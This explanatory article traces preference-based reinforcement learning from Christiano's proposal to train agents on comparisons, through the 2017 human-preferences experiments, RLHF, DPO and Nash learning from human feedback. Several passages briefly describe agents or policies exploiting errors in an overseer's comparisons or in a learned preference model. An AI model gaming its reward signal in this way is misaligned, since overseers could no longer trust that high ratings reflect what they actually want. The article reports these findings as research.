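# Christiano's "Optimizing with comparisons" and preference-based reinforcement learning

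## Christiano's proposal to train agents on comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains AI agents on judgments about which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead gives each behaviour a numerical reward, and the agent learns by trial and error to get higher rewards. The best-known offshoot of preference-based methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn language models into chat assistants.

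The computer scientist Paul Christiano made an early case for comparisons in AI safety. Around 2015 or 2016, he published a short post, *Optimizing with comparisons*, on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a series of speculative essays on safe AI design. He argued that people find it easier to compare two actions than to score one. He also noticed that comparisons can contradict each other, and that training on contradictory comparisons amounts to playing a zero-sum game, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. He thought the game's equilibrium was a good enough goal for an agent.

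A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to maximize. For a board game, a programmer can define the reward in one line: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Nobody can do this for tasks like writing a helpful email, so a person or another AI system has to judge what the agent does. Christiano calls this judge the *overseer*.

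Christiano described this kind of agent in an earlier post, *Approval directed agents*. Most thinking about AI safety at the time was about how to make the goals that machines pursue agreeable to people. Christiano instead proposed an agent, Arthur, with an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The scheme needs ratings, and *Optimizing with comparisons* begins with the difficulty of giving them.

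### Why scores are hard to give

Christiano imagined himself as an overseer who must give every action a score V(a) between 0 and 1, and found the task very hard. Whether a draft reply to a customer deserves 0.6 or 0.8 depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have written. A clumsy draft may be the best that a weak system can manage, but a failure for a strong one. Judging which of two drafts is better is much easier.

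In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano rejects the idea of having a rater spread scores over the whole scale so that any two importantly different actions get clearly different numbers. The scores would have to be both sensitive and consistent. If two slightly different actions get the same score, the agent has no incentive to prefer the better one. But the rater must also apply the scale the same way every time, so that 0.71 means the same on Monday as on Friday, and this gets harder as the distinctions get finer.

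Even scores that are right on average contain random error. Christiano gives an example in a later post on designing rewards, in which an overseer wants to know how drinking a cup of coffee will affect Alice's life. The overseer could estimate how happy Alice will be in a year with the coffee and without it, then subtract. But both estimates depend on guesses about everything else that might happen to her that year, and the errors in those guesses are much larger than the effect of the coffee. The overseer can avoid most of those guesses by considering only the difference the coffee makes.

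In an invented example, one action is worth 0.70 and another 0.72, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, seven times the true gap, so the scores rank the actions correctly only about 56% of the time. If the noise in a direct comparison has a standard deviation of only 0.02, the comparison is right about 84% of the time. The overseer would have to average 50 independent scores for each action to do as well.

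The argument depends on the assumption that a direct comparison has noise of only 0.02. If the noise were 0.14, a comparison would be no better than a pair of separate scores. For the difference between two separate scores to have noise as low as 0.02, their errors would need a correlation of 0.98. That is plausible when the two actions have nearly everything in common, as Alice's year with the coffee and her year without it do, but less plausible when they have little in common. Christiano presented the smaller noise as a hope and gave no measurements.

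### How to train on comparisons

Christiano replaces V with a comparison function C(a, a′), a judgment between −1 and 1 of how much better action a is than action a′. The value is positive if a is better and negative if a′ is better. Swapping the actions flips the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). If a rater's answers depend on the order of the options, the designer can restore this property by asking in both orders and taking half the difference between the two answers. Christiano suspected that raters would find it easiest to give only the values +1 and −1, perhaps with 0 for a tie.

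*Optimizing with comparisons* contains two training rules. One uses gradient ascent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to increase some quantity. The current policy produces two independent actions, a and a′, and the overseer compares them. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the average of C(a, a′), counting only their effect on a and treating a′ as the move of a fixed opponent.

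That restriction to the first argument is essential. Let J(θ, φ) be the average of C(a, a′) when a comes from a policy with parameters θ and a′ from a policy with parameters φ. J(θ, θ) is 0 for every θ, because a policy competing with itself is as likely to produce any two actions in one order as in the other. If θ and φ changed together, the slope would therefore always be zero. The rule instead follows the slope of J in θ alone, with φ held at the current value of θ, and then resets φ to match the new policy.

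The other rule is for evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates and reproduces the fitter ones more. The fitness of a candidate x is the average of C(x, y) over opponents y from the current population. Under both rules, the competition improves along with the agent. A mediocre action wins comparisons early in training, when the alternatives are weak, and loses them later. This resolves the rater's original complaint, because nobody has to know in advance what counts as good for a system of this ability.

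Training on scores is a special case of training on comparisons. If the overseer has consistent scores V in mind, C(a, a′) can be set to V(a) − V(a′), and training then raises the average of V(a) minus the average of V(a′). The update treats the a′ term as a constant, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary maximisation of V. In the evolutionary version, a candidate's fitness is its own score minus the population's average score, which ranks the candidates exactly as V does.

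### When the comparisons form a cycle

The reverse does not hold, because some sets of comparisons fit no scores. If the overseer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A), which is impossible. Such preferences are *intransitive*. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that transitivity is one of the conditions under which a single utility function can represent a person's preferences, according to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947).

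Cycles can arise even when the overseer is not confused. Suppose three raters rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about search engine users, whose preferences as a population can be intransitive even when each user's are transitive.

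In a cycle there is no best action, because some other action beats each one. Christiano therefore treats C as the payoff of a game in which two players each propose an action. The player who proposes a receives C(a, a′), and the player who proposes a′ receives C(a′, a), which is the same amount with the opposite sign. A player who always proposes the same action will lose to an opponent who knows which action beats it, so good play has to be random. The *minimax equilibrium* is the strategy, possibly random, that gives the best guaranteed average result against any opponent. Since both players have the same options and payoffs, that result is zero, so a player who uses this strategy does not lose on average. Christiano notes that his training rules lead to this equilibrium if they converge. When C comes from scores, the equilibrium is to take the action with the highest score.

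Suppose that A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.2, and C beats A by 0.4. The equilibrium is a mixture of A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/2. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two (here 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6). The table shows the result of each option against this mixture.

| Option | Against A (1/6) | Against B (1/3) | Against C (1/2) | Average |
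|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.067 − 0.067 = 0 |

No option gains anything against the mixture, so no combination of options does either. A gets the smallest share even though it has the biggest win in the table, because the mixture has to stop an opponent from profiting by playing A, and only C beats A.

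If the overseer reports only which option is better, every win counts as 1 and the equilibrium plays each option with probability 1/3. Each option then wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and is compared with itself the rest of the time, so its average payoff is again zero. This even mixture is not quite an equilibrium under the original margins, because A would average about 0.07 against it. Christiano thought the equilibrium was acceptable for most of his purposes even when C discards the strength of preference.

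### What the equilibrium guarantees

It is not obvious that an overseer should want an agent to play an equilibrium. Christiano called it "really the only possibly-sensible solution" for preferences in the form of comparisons, but immediately added that it might still not be sensible. His case for it in *Optimizing with comparisons* rests on the guarantee that, for any action x that the equilibrium sometimes plays and any alternative y, there is some plausible action z for which C(x, z) > C(y, z). No alternative reliably outperforms x, because x does better than it against at least one plausible action.

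The worked cycle is an example of this. B loses to A by 0.6, but it can still be worth playing because it beats C by 0.2, while A loses to C by 0.4.

The strict inequality does not hold in general. Let y be an exact copy of x, or a different action that the overseer scores identically in every comparison. Then C(x, z) equals C(y, z) for every z. The claim is correct with ≥ in place of >. No action can average more than zero against the equilibrium, because an opponent could then gain by playing it. The equilibrium averages exactly zero against itself, and this is a weighted average of the results of the actions it plays. Since none of those results is positive, each must be exactly zero. So x averages zero against the equilibrium and y averages zero or less, which means that y cannot do strictly better than x against every z that the equilibrium plays. The strict inequality fails only if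 x and y score the same against all of those z, so the correction weakens Christiano's claim only slightly.

He also mentions a guarantee that he says he does not need, that x does strictly better than y on average against a random action from the system. This guarantee needs the same correction, which weakens it more than it did the earlier one. In the example cycle, A, B and C all average zero, so none does strictly better than the others.

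The agent in the example plays B a third of the time, although the overseer clearly prefers A to B. Any fixed choice would have the same problem, since the overseer also prefers C to A and B to C. In his later post on rewards, Christiano described the equilibrium more cautiously, as a way to ensure that the agent does nothing unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. This guarantee doesn't cover options that the agent fails to think of. It is also defined by the overseer's comparisons, so an agent that exploits a consistent error in them still satisfies it.

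### The same solution under other names

The equilibrium had been published decades earlier, though Christiano does not mention this in the post. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace it to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and list later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. The payoff is the majority margin, the share of voters who prefer one option minus the share who prefer the other. This margin is a valid comparison function because it lies between −1 and 1 and changes sign when the options are swapped. Some of these researchers used the full margins and others only the signs, a choice Christiano left open.

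The closest forerunner in machine learning came out in February 2015. Dudík and colleagues worked on *dueling bandits*, a problem that dates from 2009, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, finds out which of them wins, and looks for the best one. A search engine is in this position when it mixes two rankings of web pages and watches which results a user clicks. Most earlier work had assumed a *Condorcet winner*, a single action that beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues dropped the assumption and defined the *von Neumann winner*, a randomised choice that beats or ties every alternative. If w(a) is the probability of choosing a, and P(a, b) is the average result of a duel that counts +1 when a wins and −1 when b wins, the condition is

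Σₐ w(a) P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every action b.

This is the minimax equilibrium of the comparison game. The inequality must be weak because the winner can only tie with itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every table of comparisons has such a winner, and if a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner always plays it. Dudík and colleagues also extended the idea from actions to policies, which choose an action based on the situation. They let two policies duel in a random situation, average the results over situations, and look for a von Neumann winner among the policies.

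Their work also tests Christiano's claim about the only sensible solution, since there are other ways to choose from contradictory comparisons. The Borda winner is the action with the best average result against an action picked uniformly at random, and the Copeland winner is the action that wins the most pairwise comparisons. Adding a duplicate option can change both winners. In the worked cycle, A and C tie as Borda winners with an average of about 0.07, and every option has one Copeland win. If an exact copy of B is added, A beats both copies easily and becomes the sole winner by both methods, although no preference has changed. The equilibrium splits B's one-third probability between the two copies and leaves the probabilities of A and C unchanged. This is an advantage for training, because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

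Brandl and colleagues supply a stronger argument, a uniqueness theorem. They show that, under some mild background conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule with two properties. First, if two separate groups of voters would both choose a certain lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Second, adding variants of one option leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged, and the variants divide their own share as they would in a contest among themselves. The theorem assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking, so it does not strictly cover a single overseer whose preferences are cyclic. It also does not cover a game that keeps only the sign of each majority, which is a different rule and must therefore violate one of the conditions. Still, the theorem makes Christiano's claim look much better founded than his post does.

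Learning from comparisons was older still. Bradley and Terry had published a statistical model for turning comparisons into scores in 1952, and researchers had been working on preference-based reinforcement learning since about 2011. Christiano mainly contributed a purpose, which was to keep capable AI systems doing what people approve of. To do this, he wanted to use the overseer's comparisons as the payoff and a large learned policy as the player. For methods, he pointed to techniques that already worked for two-player games with very many positions.

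### One learner on both sides

Besides comparisons, Christiano considered another remedy for the missing scale. In one of his earlier proposals, the overseer has unlimited time and can list the possible actions and inspect the agent closely enough to learn what it is capable of, which gives a score a proper context. Christiano saw nothing wrong with this in theory, but no existing evaluation process could do it.

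Another of his proposals gives each action to a critic, who may suggest a better one, and the overseer lowers the action's rating if the suggestion is good. Christiano regarded comparison as a simpler and cleaner version of this scheme. Comparison separates the choice between two options from the other kinds of argument and assistance that AI systems might offer a human judge. It also removes the need for a separate critic. In *Optimizing with comparisons* he stresses that the same learning system can play both sides of the game, and that neither player has to move second. Dudík and colleagues had come close to this with an algorithm in which two independent copies of a learner compete with each other. Christiano's version takes both actions from one policy, and he considered it a very simple change to existing training procedures.

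One of the two uses Christiano suggested is imitation. In the approach he had in mind, a classifier learns to tell human behaviour from machine behaviour while an agent learns to fool it. He proposed showing the classifier a human recording and a machine recording together and training it to pick out the human one. Its choices would then train the agent directly. He did not know whether this would be more robust. He wrote that it would make no difference for the simple classifier in a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng, but that with more complex classifiers it might help early in training, when the agent still imitates poorly.

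Christiano called the other use, human feedback, the most important. People are slow and expensive judges, so *Reward engineering*, an earlier post on the same blog, had suggested training a system to predict their judgments and using the predictions in place of real feedback. *Efficient feedback* explained that a fixed set of labelled examples would not be enough, because when the space of possible outputs is large, feedback on one algorithm's outputs is of little use for training another. With comparisons, the predictor learns which of two outputs a person would prefer, and its predictions train the agent. Christiano expected this to work significantly better than predicting scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs are pretty bad. A rater who would score them all close to zero can still pick the less bad of two. He and his collaborators put this version into practice in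 2017, and *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) announced an algorithm that infers what people want from their choices between two proposed behaviours.

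## From the proposal to reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes that algorithm in full. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate or define with a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to watch, so they trained a model to predict human judgments and used its predictions as the reward, as Christiano had proposed.

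### How the method works

The agent begins with random actions. The software shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. A neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict the person's answers by giving a number to each moment of behaviour. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise this predicted reward. These steps run in parallel, so the person keeps seeing the agent's latest behaviour and the reward model keeps learning from new answers.

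To get from numbers to predicted preferences, the researchers used the *Bradley–Terry model*, the 1952 statistical model mentioned above. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network gives to the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ matters. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. For totals of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to minimise

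loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)],

where the sum runs over the comparisons collected so far. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values swap, and for a tie both are ½. In the example, choosing the clip with the total of 2 adds 0.31 to the loss, while the opposite choice adds 1.31 and pushes the network harder to change its numbers.

People sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. The correction matters more when the gap between R₁ and R₂ is large. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 10, a wrong answer adds 10 to the loss without the correction and about 3 with it.

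The formula constrains only the total reward for each clip. A total of 2 over two steps could come from 1 + 1 or from 3 − 1, and the person's answer can't show which, but the policy learns from the reward at each step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, consider this a core limitation of existing preference-based methods. They score whole segments when training the policy too, and their method did better than established ones on simulated robotics tasks. Their preference labels came from a program with access to expert measures of performance, not from people.

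The 2017 comparisons also differ from those in Christiano's post, which were between two actions the agent could take in the same situation. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues note that the two clips almost never start from the same state. The instructions told people to pick the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent got there. Comparing clips with different starting states loses much of the advantage in the coffee example, where the two options shared nearly everything.

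### Results with human judges

The researchers mostly used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its success. Contractors judged most of the clips after reading a short description of the task. For reference, the researchers also trained agents on the true reward and on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

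| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 per game | Mixed, from failure on Qbert to better than the true reward on Enduro |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
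| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the game, but confused by changes of background |

The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so the experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. They did clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. In the conference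 version, they added that the cause might be technical, such as a change in the relative scale of the rewards.

The Atari results varied by game. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the true reward. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. With synthetic comparisons, the Qbert agent eventually did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

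Every result with human feedback on these benchmarks comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so small differences between human and synthetic feedback mean little. The near-match across eight robotics tasks is more convincing than the result on any one task, although one of the researchers, rather than a contractor, judged the clips for two of the eight.

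The backflip had no existing reward function, so the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it. The 900 comparisons took less than an hour. In that time the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to Amodei and colleagues. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which worked but produced a backflip they found much less elegant.

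### Why the comparisons have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. The result was extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The reward model had seen only the behaviour of an untrained agent, and had learned only part of the true reward from it. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and seldom scores, so its clips probably contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. Once the policy has learned to return every ball, it reaches situations that the early clips did not cover, and no new comparisons show that an endless volley scores nothing. The comparisons in this experiment were synthetic and contained no errors, so human mistakes can't explain the failure. Christiano had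 described this problem with fixed sets of feedback on his blog. Here it arose because feedback on an early version of the agent did not cover the behaviour of a later version.

### The test of comparisons against scores

The researchers used comparisons mainly because they had found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They give no figures for this and report no experiment in which the same people score and compare the same clips. They also don't report how often people contradict themselves with either method.

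"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from numerical scores. In one condition, a program reported which of two clips had the higher true reward. In the other, it reported each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. On Atari, the two methods often performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

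An exact total contains more information than a comparison, so the advantage of comparisons in robotics must come from the learning process. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause is that the size of the rewards varies substantially, which makes the totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the network to get the order right. On Atari they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, which removed this difficulty. Both kinds of label were free of noise, so the experiment is evidence that comparisons are easier for a network to learn from, but it doesn't show whether people judge more consistently with them.

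Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made a similar remark in a footnote to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In their early experiments, people had struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. The footnote gave no figures either, and added that comparisons were "almost as useful" in synthetic tests, which suggests that they lose a little information but are easier for people to judge.

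### A score in place of the game

The 2017 method keeps the comparisons and the learned predictor of human judgment from *Optimizing with comparisons*. The standard of comparison still rises as the agent improves, because the clips come from its recent behaviour.

However, this method drops the game. The reward model scores each behaviour separately, and the policy maximizes that score without an opponent, so the method cannot represent cyclic preferences. Scoring behaviours separately let the researchers use standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and it lets a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons evaluate millions of moments one at a time.

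The 2017 paper does not cite Christiano's post or the work of Dudík and colleagues on von Neumann winners. Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the field to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The paper's connection to the post is therefore that Christiano worked on both and that they share an idea. The 2017 team claimed that the scale of their work was new. Akrour and colleagues had worked with at most four degrees of freedom and hand-designed features, while the 2017 agents controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and played Atari from the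 screen image.

### The move to language models

Ziegler and colleagues, who included Christiano, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, and 5,000 such choices were enough to change its style. The lasting addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy and ρ is the original model, the policy maximizes the average of

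r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

The penalty grows when the policy makes an answer much more likely than the original model did, and β sets its strength. It keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. Fresh comparisons helped here too when the task was summarizing Reddit posts. Judges preferred the model trained with continuing feedback over one trained with feedback only on the original model's outputs 71% of the time. Fresh comparisons made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

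Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of the gains came from the longer summaries that the models trained on feedback wrote, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points.

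Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. To save time, each judge ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Ranking also rules out cycles among a single judge's comparisons. Different judges agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The study gives no such figure for scores, so it doesn't show whether comparisons or scores are more consistent.

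In 2023, a group at Stanford found a way to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective above. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

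Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone. If people preferred answer w to answer l, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/ρ(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/ρ(l|x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The policy can now learn directly from a fixed set of comparisons, as a classifier would, without reinforcement learning.

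For example, if β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the implied rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53%. For a predicted preference of 73%, the preferred answer has to become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other. In a long answer, a slight change in each token's probability is enough to produce this, because the answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

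In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did as well as or better than RLHF with a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues mention the von Neumann winner in their review of earlier work, but their method still assumes that a hidden score explains people's preferences.

### Comparisons in current training

Developers now combine comparisons with other kinds of feedback. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two that have become common. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. For open-ended tasks, an AI judge can check a response against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and combine the results into a single score.

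The open language model Olmo 3 learns from comparisons after imitation learning and before training on verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses this stage to make the model more capable, whereas earlier work had mainly used such training to match human preferences. Once a model is about as good as the answers it imitates, further imitation teaches it little, but it can still learn from the contrast between those answers and worse ones.

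*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 comparison set of 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The developers assume that the larger model's answer is better, so nobody compares the two. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. At least 250,000 of the comparisons therefore involved no human judge.

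Training on pairs of this kind doesn't always improve a model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using answers from the same large and small models to train another model, Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks. A straightforward run of DPO made the model less accurate. Its developers suspected that the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks were the cause. With those switched off, DPO improved the model's helpfulness and preserved its reasoning.

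The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved further from the 2017 design. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has dropped the conventional reward model, which learns a score from large numbers of human annotations. The language model itself now evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it jointly to write and evaluate responses. The developers say they need only a small, varied set of human annotations.

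These developers publish their recipes in some detail. Their choices don't settle how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still rely on human comparisons.

Another argument for rubrics is that they are more informative than preferences. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric scores for two answers determine which one is better, while a preference between them doesn't reveal which criteria either one met. Suppose a rubric gives two points for a correct final answer and one for sound reasoning. A correct but badly argued answer would beat a well-argued but wrong one, and a record of the preference alone wouldn't show why.

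That argument works only if the rubric covers everything that matters and weights it properly. Rubrics ease Christiano's difficulty with scores, because "Is the final answer correct?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is this worth 0.6 or 0.8?". But someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights in advance. A judge who compares two answers can respond to a difference that nobody had thought to list.

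*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) weighs the same choice for agents that write software. Its main method has a judge compare pairs of attempts, and the researchers also explored rubrics. They found that rubrics need less computing than comparisons, since each attempt is evaluated only once, but that the results depend on how complete and well calibrated the criteria are. Comparisons have no absolute scale, so the better of two attempts may still be poor. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

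## Training on comparisons that contradict each other

RLHF's reward models give each answer a single score, and no set of scores can represent a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model predicts each percentage from the difference between two scores, and the three differences around the cycle always add up to zero. If one prediction is above 50%, at least one other must therefore be below it. The best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is log 2, or 0.69, whereas a model that predicted 70% each time would have a loss of 0.61.

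From 2023 on, several research groups went back to treating comparisons as a game, this time to train large neural networks.

### What scores do to a cycle

Munos, Valko and colleagues prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. In the example, that average is 50% for all three answers only if they are equally common. If the policy produces A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each, B wins 57% of its comparisons on average, A 50% and C 43%. B gets the highest score because it is compared with C, which it usually beats, more often than with A. If B is the rare answer instead, C gets the highest score, even though the judges' preferences are the same. When all answers are equally common, the Borda winner gets the top score, but adding a duplicate answer can change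 which answer that is.

The three raters described earlier showed that a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Munos and colleagues use a variant to show how sensitive scores can be to small changes in the population. One group of people prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, A gets the highest score, and a policy that simply maximises the score always answers A. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, it always answers B. The equilibrium changes only slightly, from 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to 33%, 33% and 34%.

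The example leaves out the penalty that RLHF normally applies for drifting from the original model. If that model is equally likely to give each of the three answers and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the policy in the first case would answer A 38% of the time, C 33% and B 29%. The policy switches suddenly from A to B only when the penalty is very weak.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't score answers individually. They start with a language model that can already pick the better of two summaries, and train it further on human comparisons.

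Two policies then compete. Let P(π over π′) be the average chance that an answer from policy π beats one from policy π′. As before, ρ is the original model. The first player tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

P(π over π′) − β KL(π, ρ) + β KL(π′, ρ),

where KL(π, ρ) is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over π's answers, the same drift penalty as in RLHF. Each player pays for its own drift and gains from the other's, so the game remains one in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With the penalty, it has exactly one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Both players use the same policy there.

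In training, the current policy writes an answer y and an opponent writes y′. The current policy's reward is

P(y over y′) − ½ − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

In the main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original model. The blend averages the two models' log-probabilities at each word, with fixed weights. If the original model has no weight, the policy plays against itself. The update is then Christiano's gradient rule with a penalty added, since it again treats the opponent as fixed.

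The experiments used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which Stiennon and colleagues collected. They used PaLM 2, a large Google language model, to evaluate the results.

| Weight on the original model in the opponent | Wins against the original model | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 98.7% | 56.1% |
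| 50% | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

A policy trained only against the original model still beat that model less often than the other policies did, and it lost badly to the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors about that one opponent.

The best result, 59.8%, is less impressive than it looks. As the weight rises, win rates fall from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rise to 56.1%. These changes exceed the sampling error of about 2 points, which suggests that training runs vary a lot. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that their method is superior, since the two approaches rely on different learned models. The preference model matched human judgments 78% of the time and the reward model 76%, so some of the gain may come from the preference model's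 slightly higher accuracy.

The gains can also occur without cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example in which scores describe every preference perfectly, yet the policy with the higher average score loses slightly more than half of its comparisons. A few very high scores can raise a policy's average without helping it win many more comparisons.

### Rewarding a behaviour by its share of wins

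*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method called *self-play preference optimisation*. The policy produces several behaviours, a judge compares them, and each behaviour's reward is the share of the others it beats. A behaviour that beats 30 of the 40 others gets 0.75. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards.

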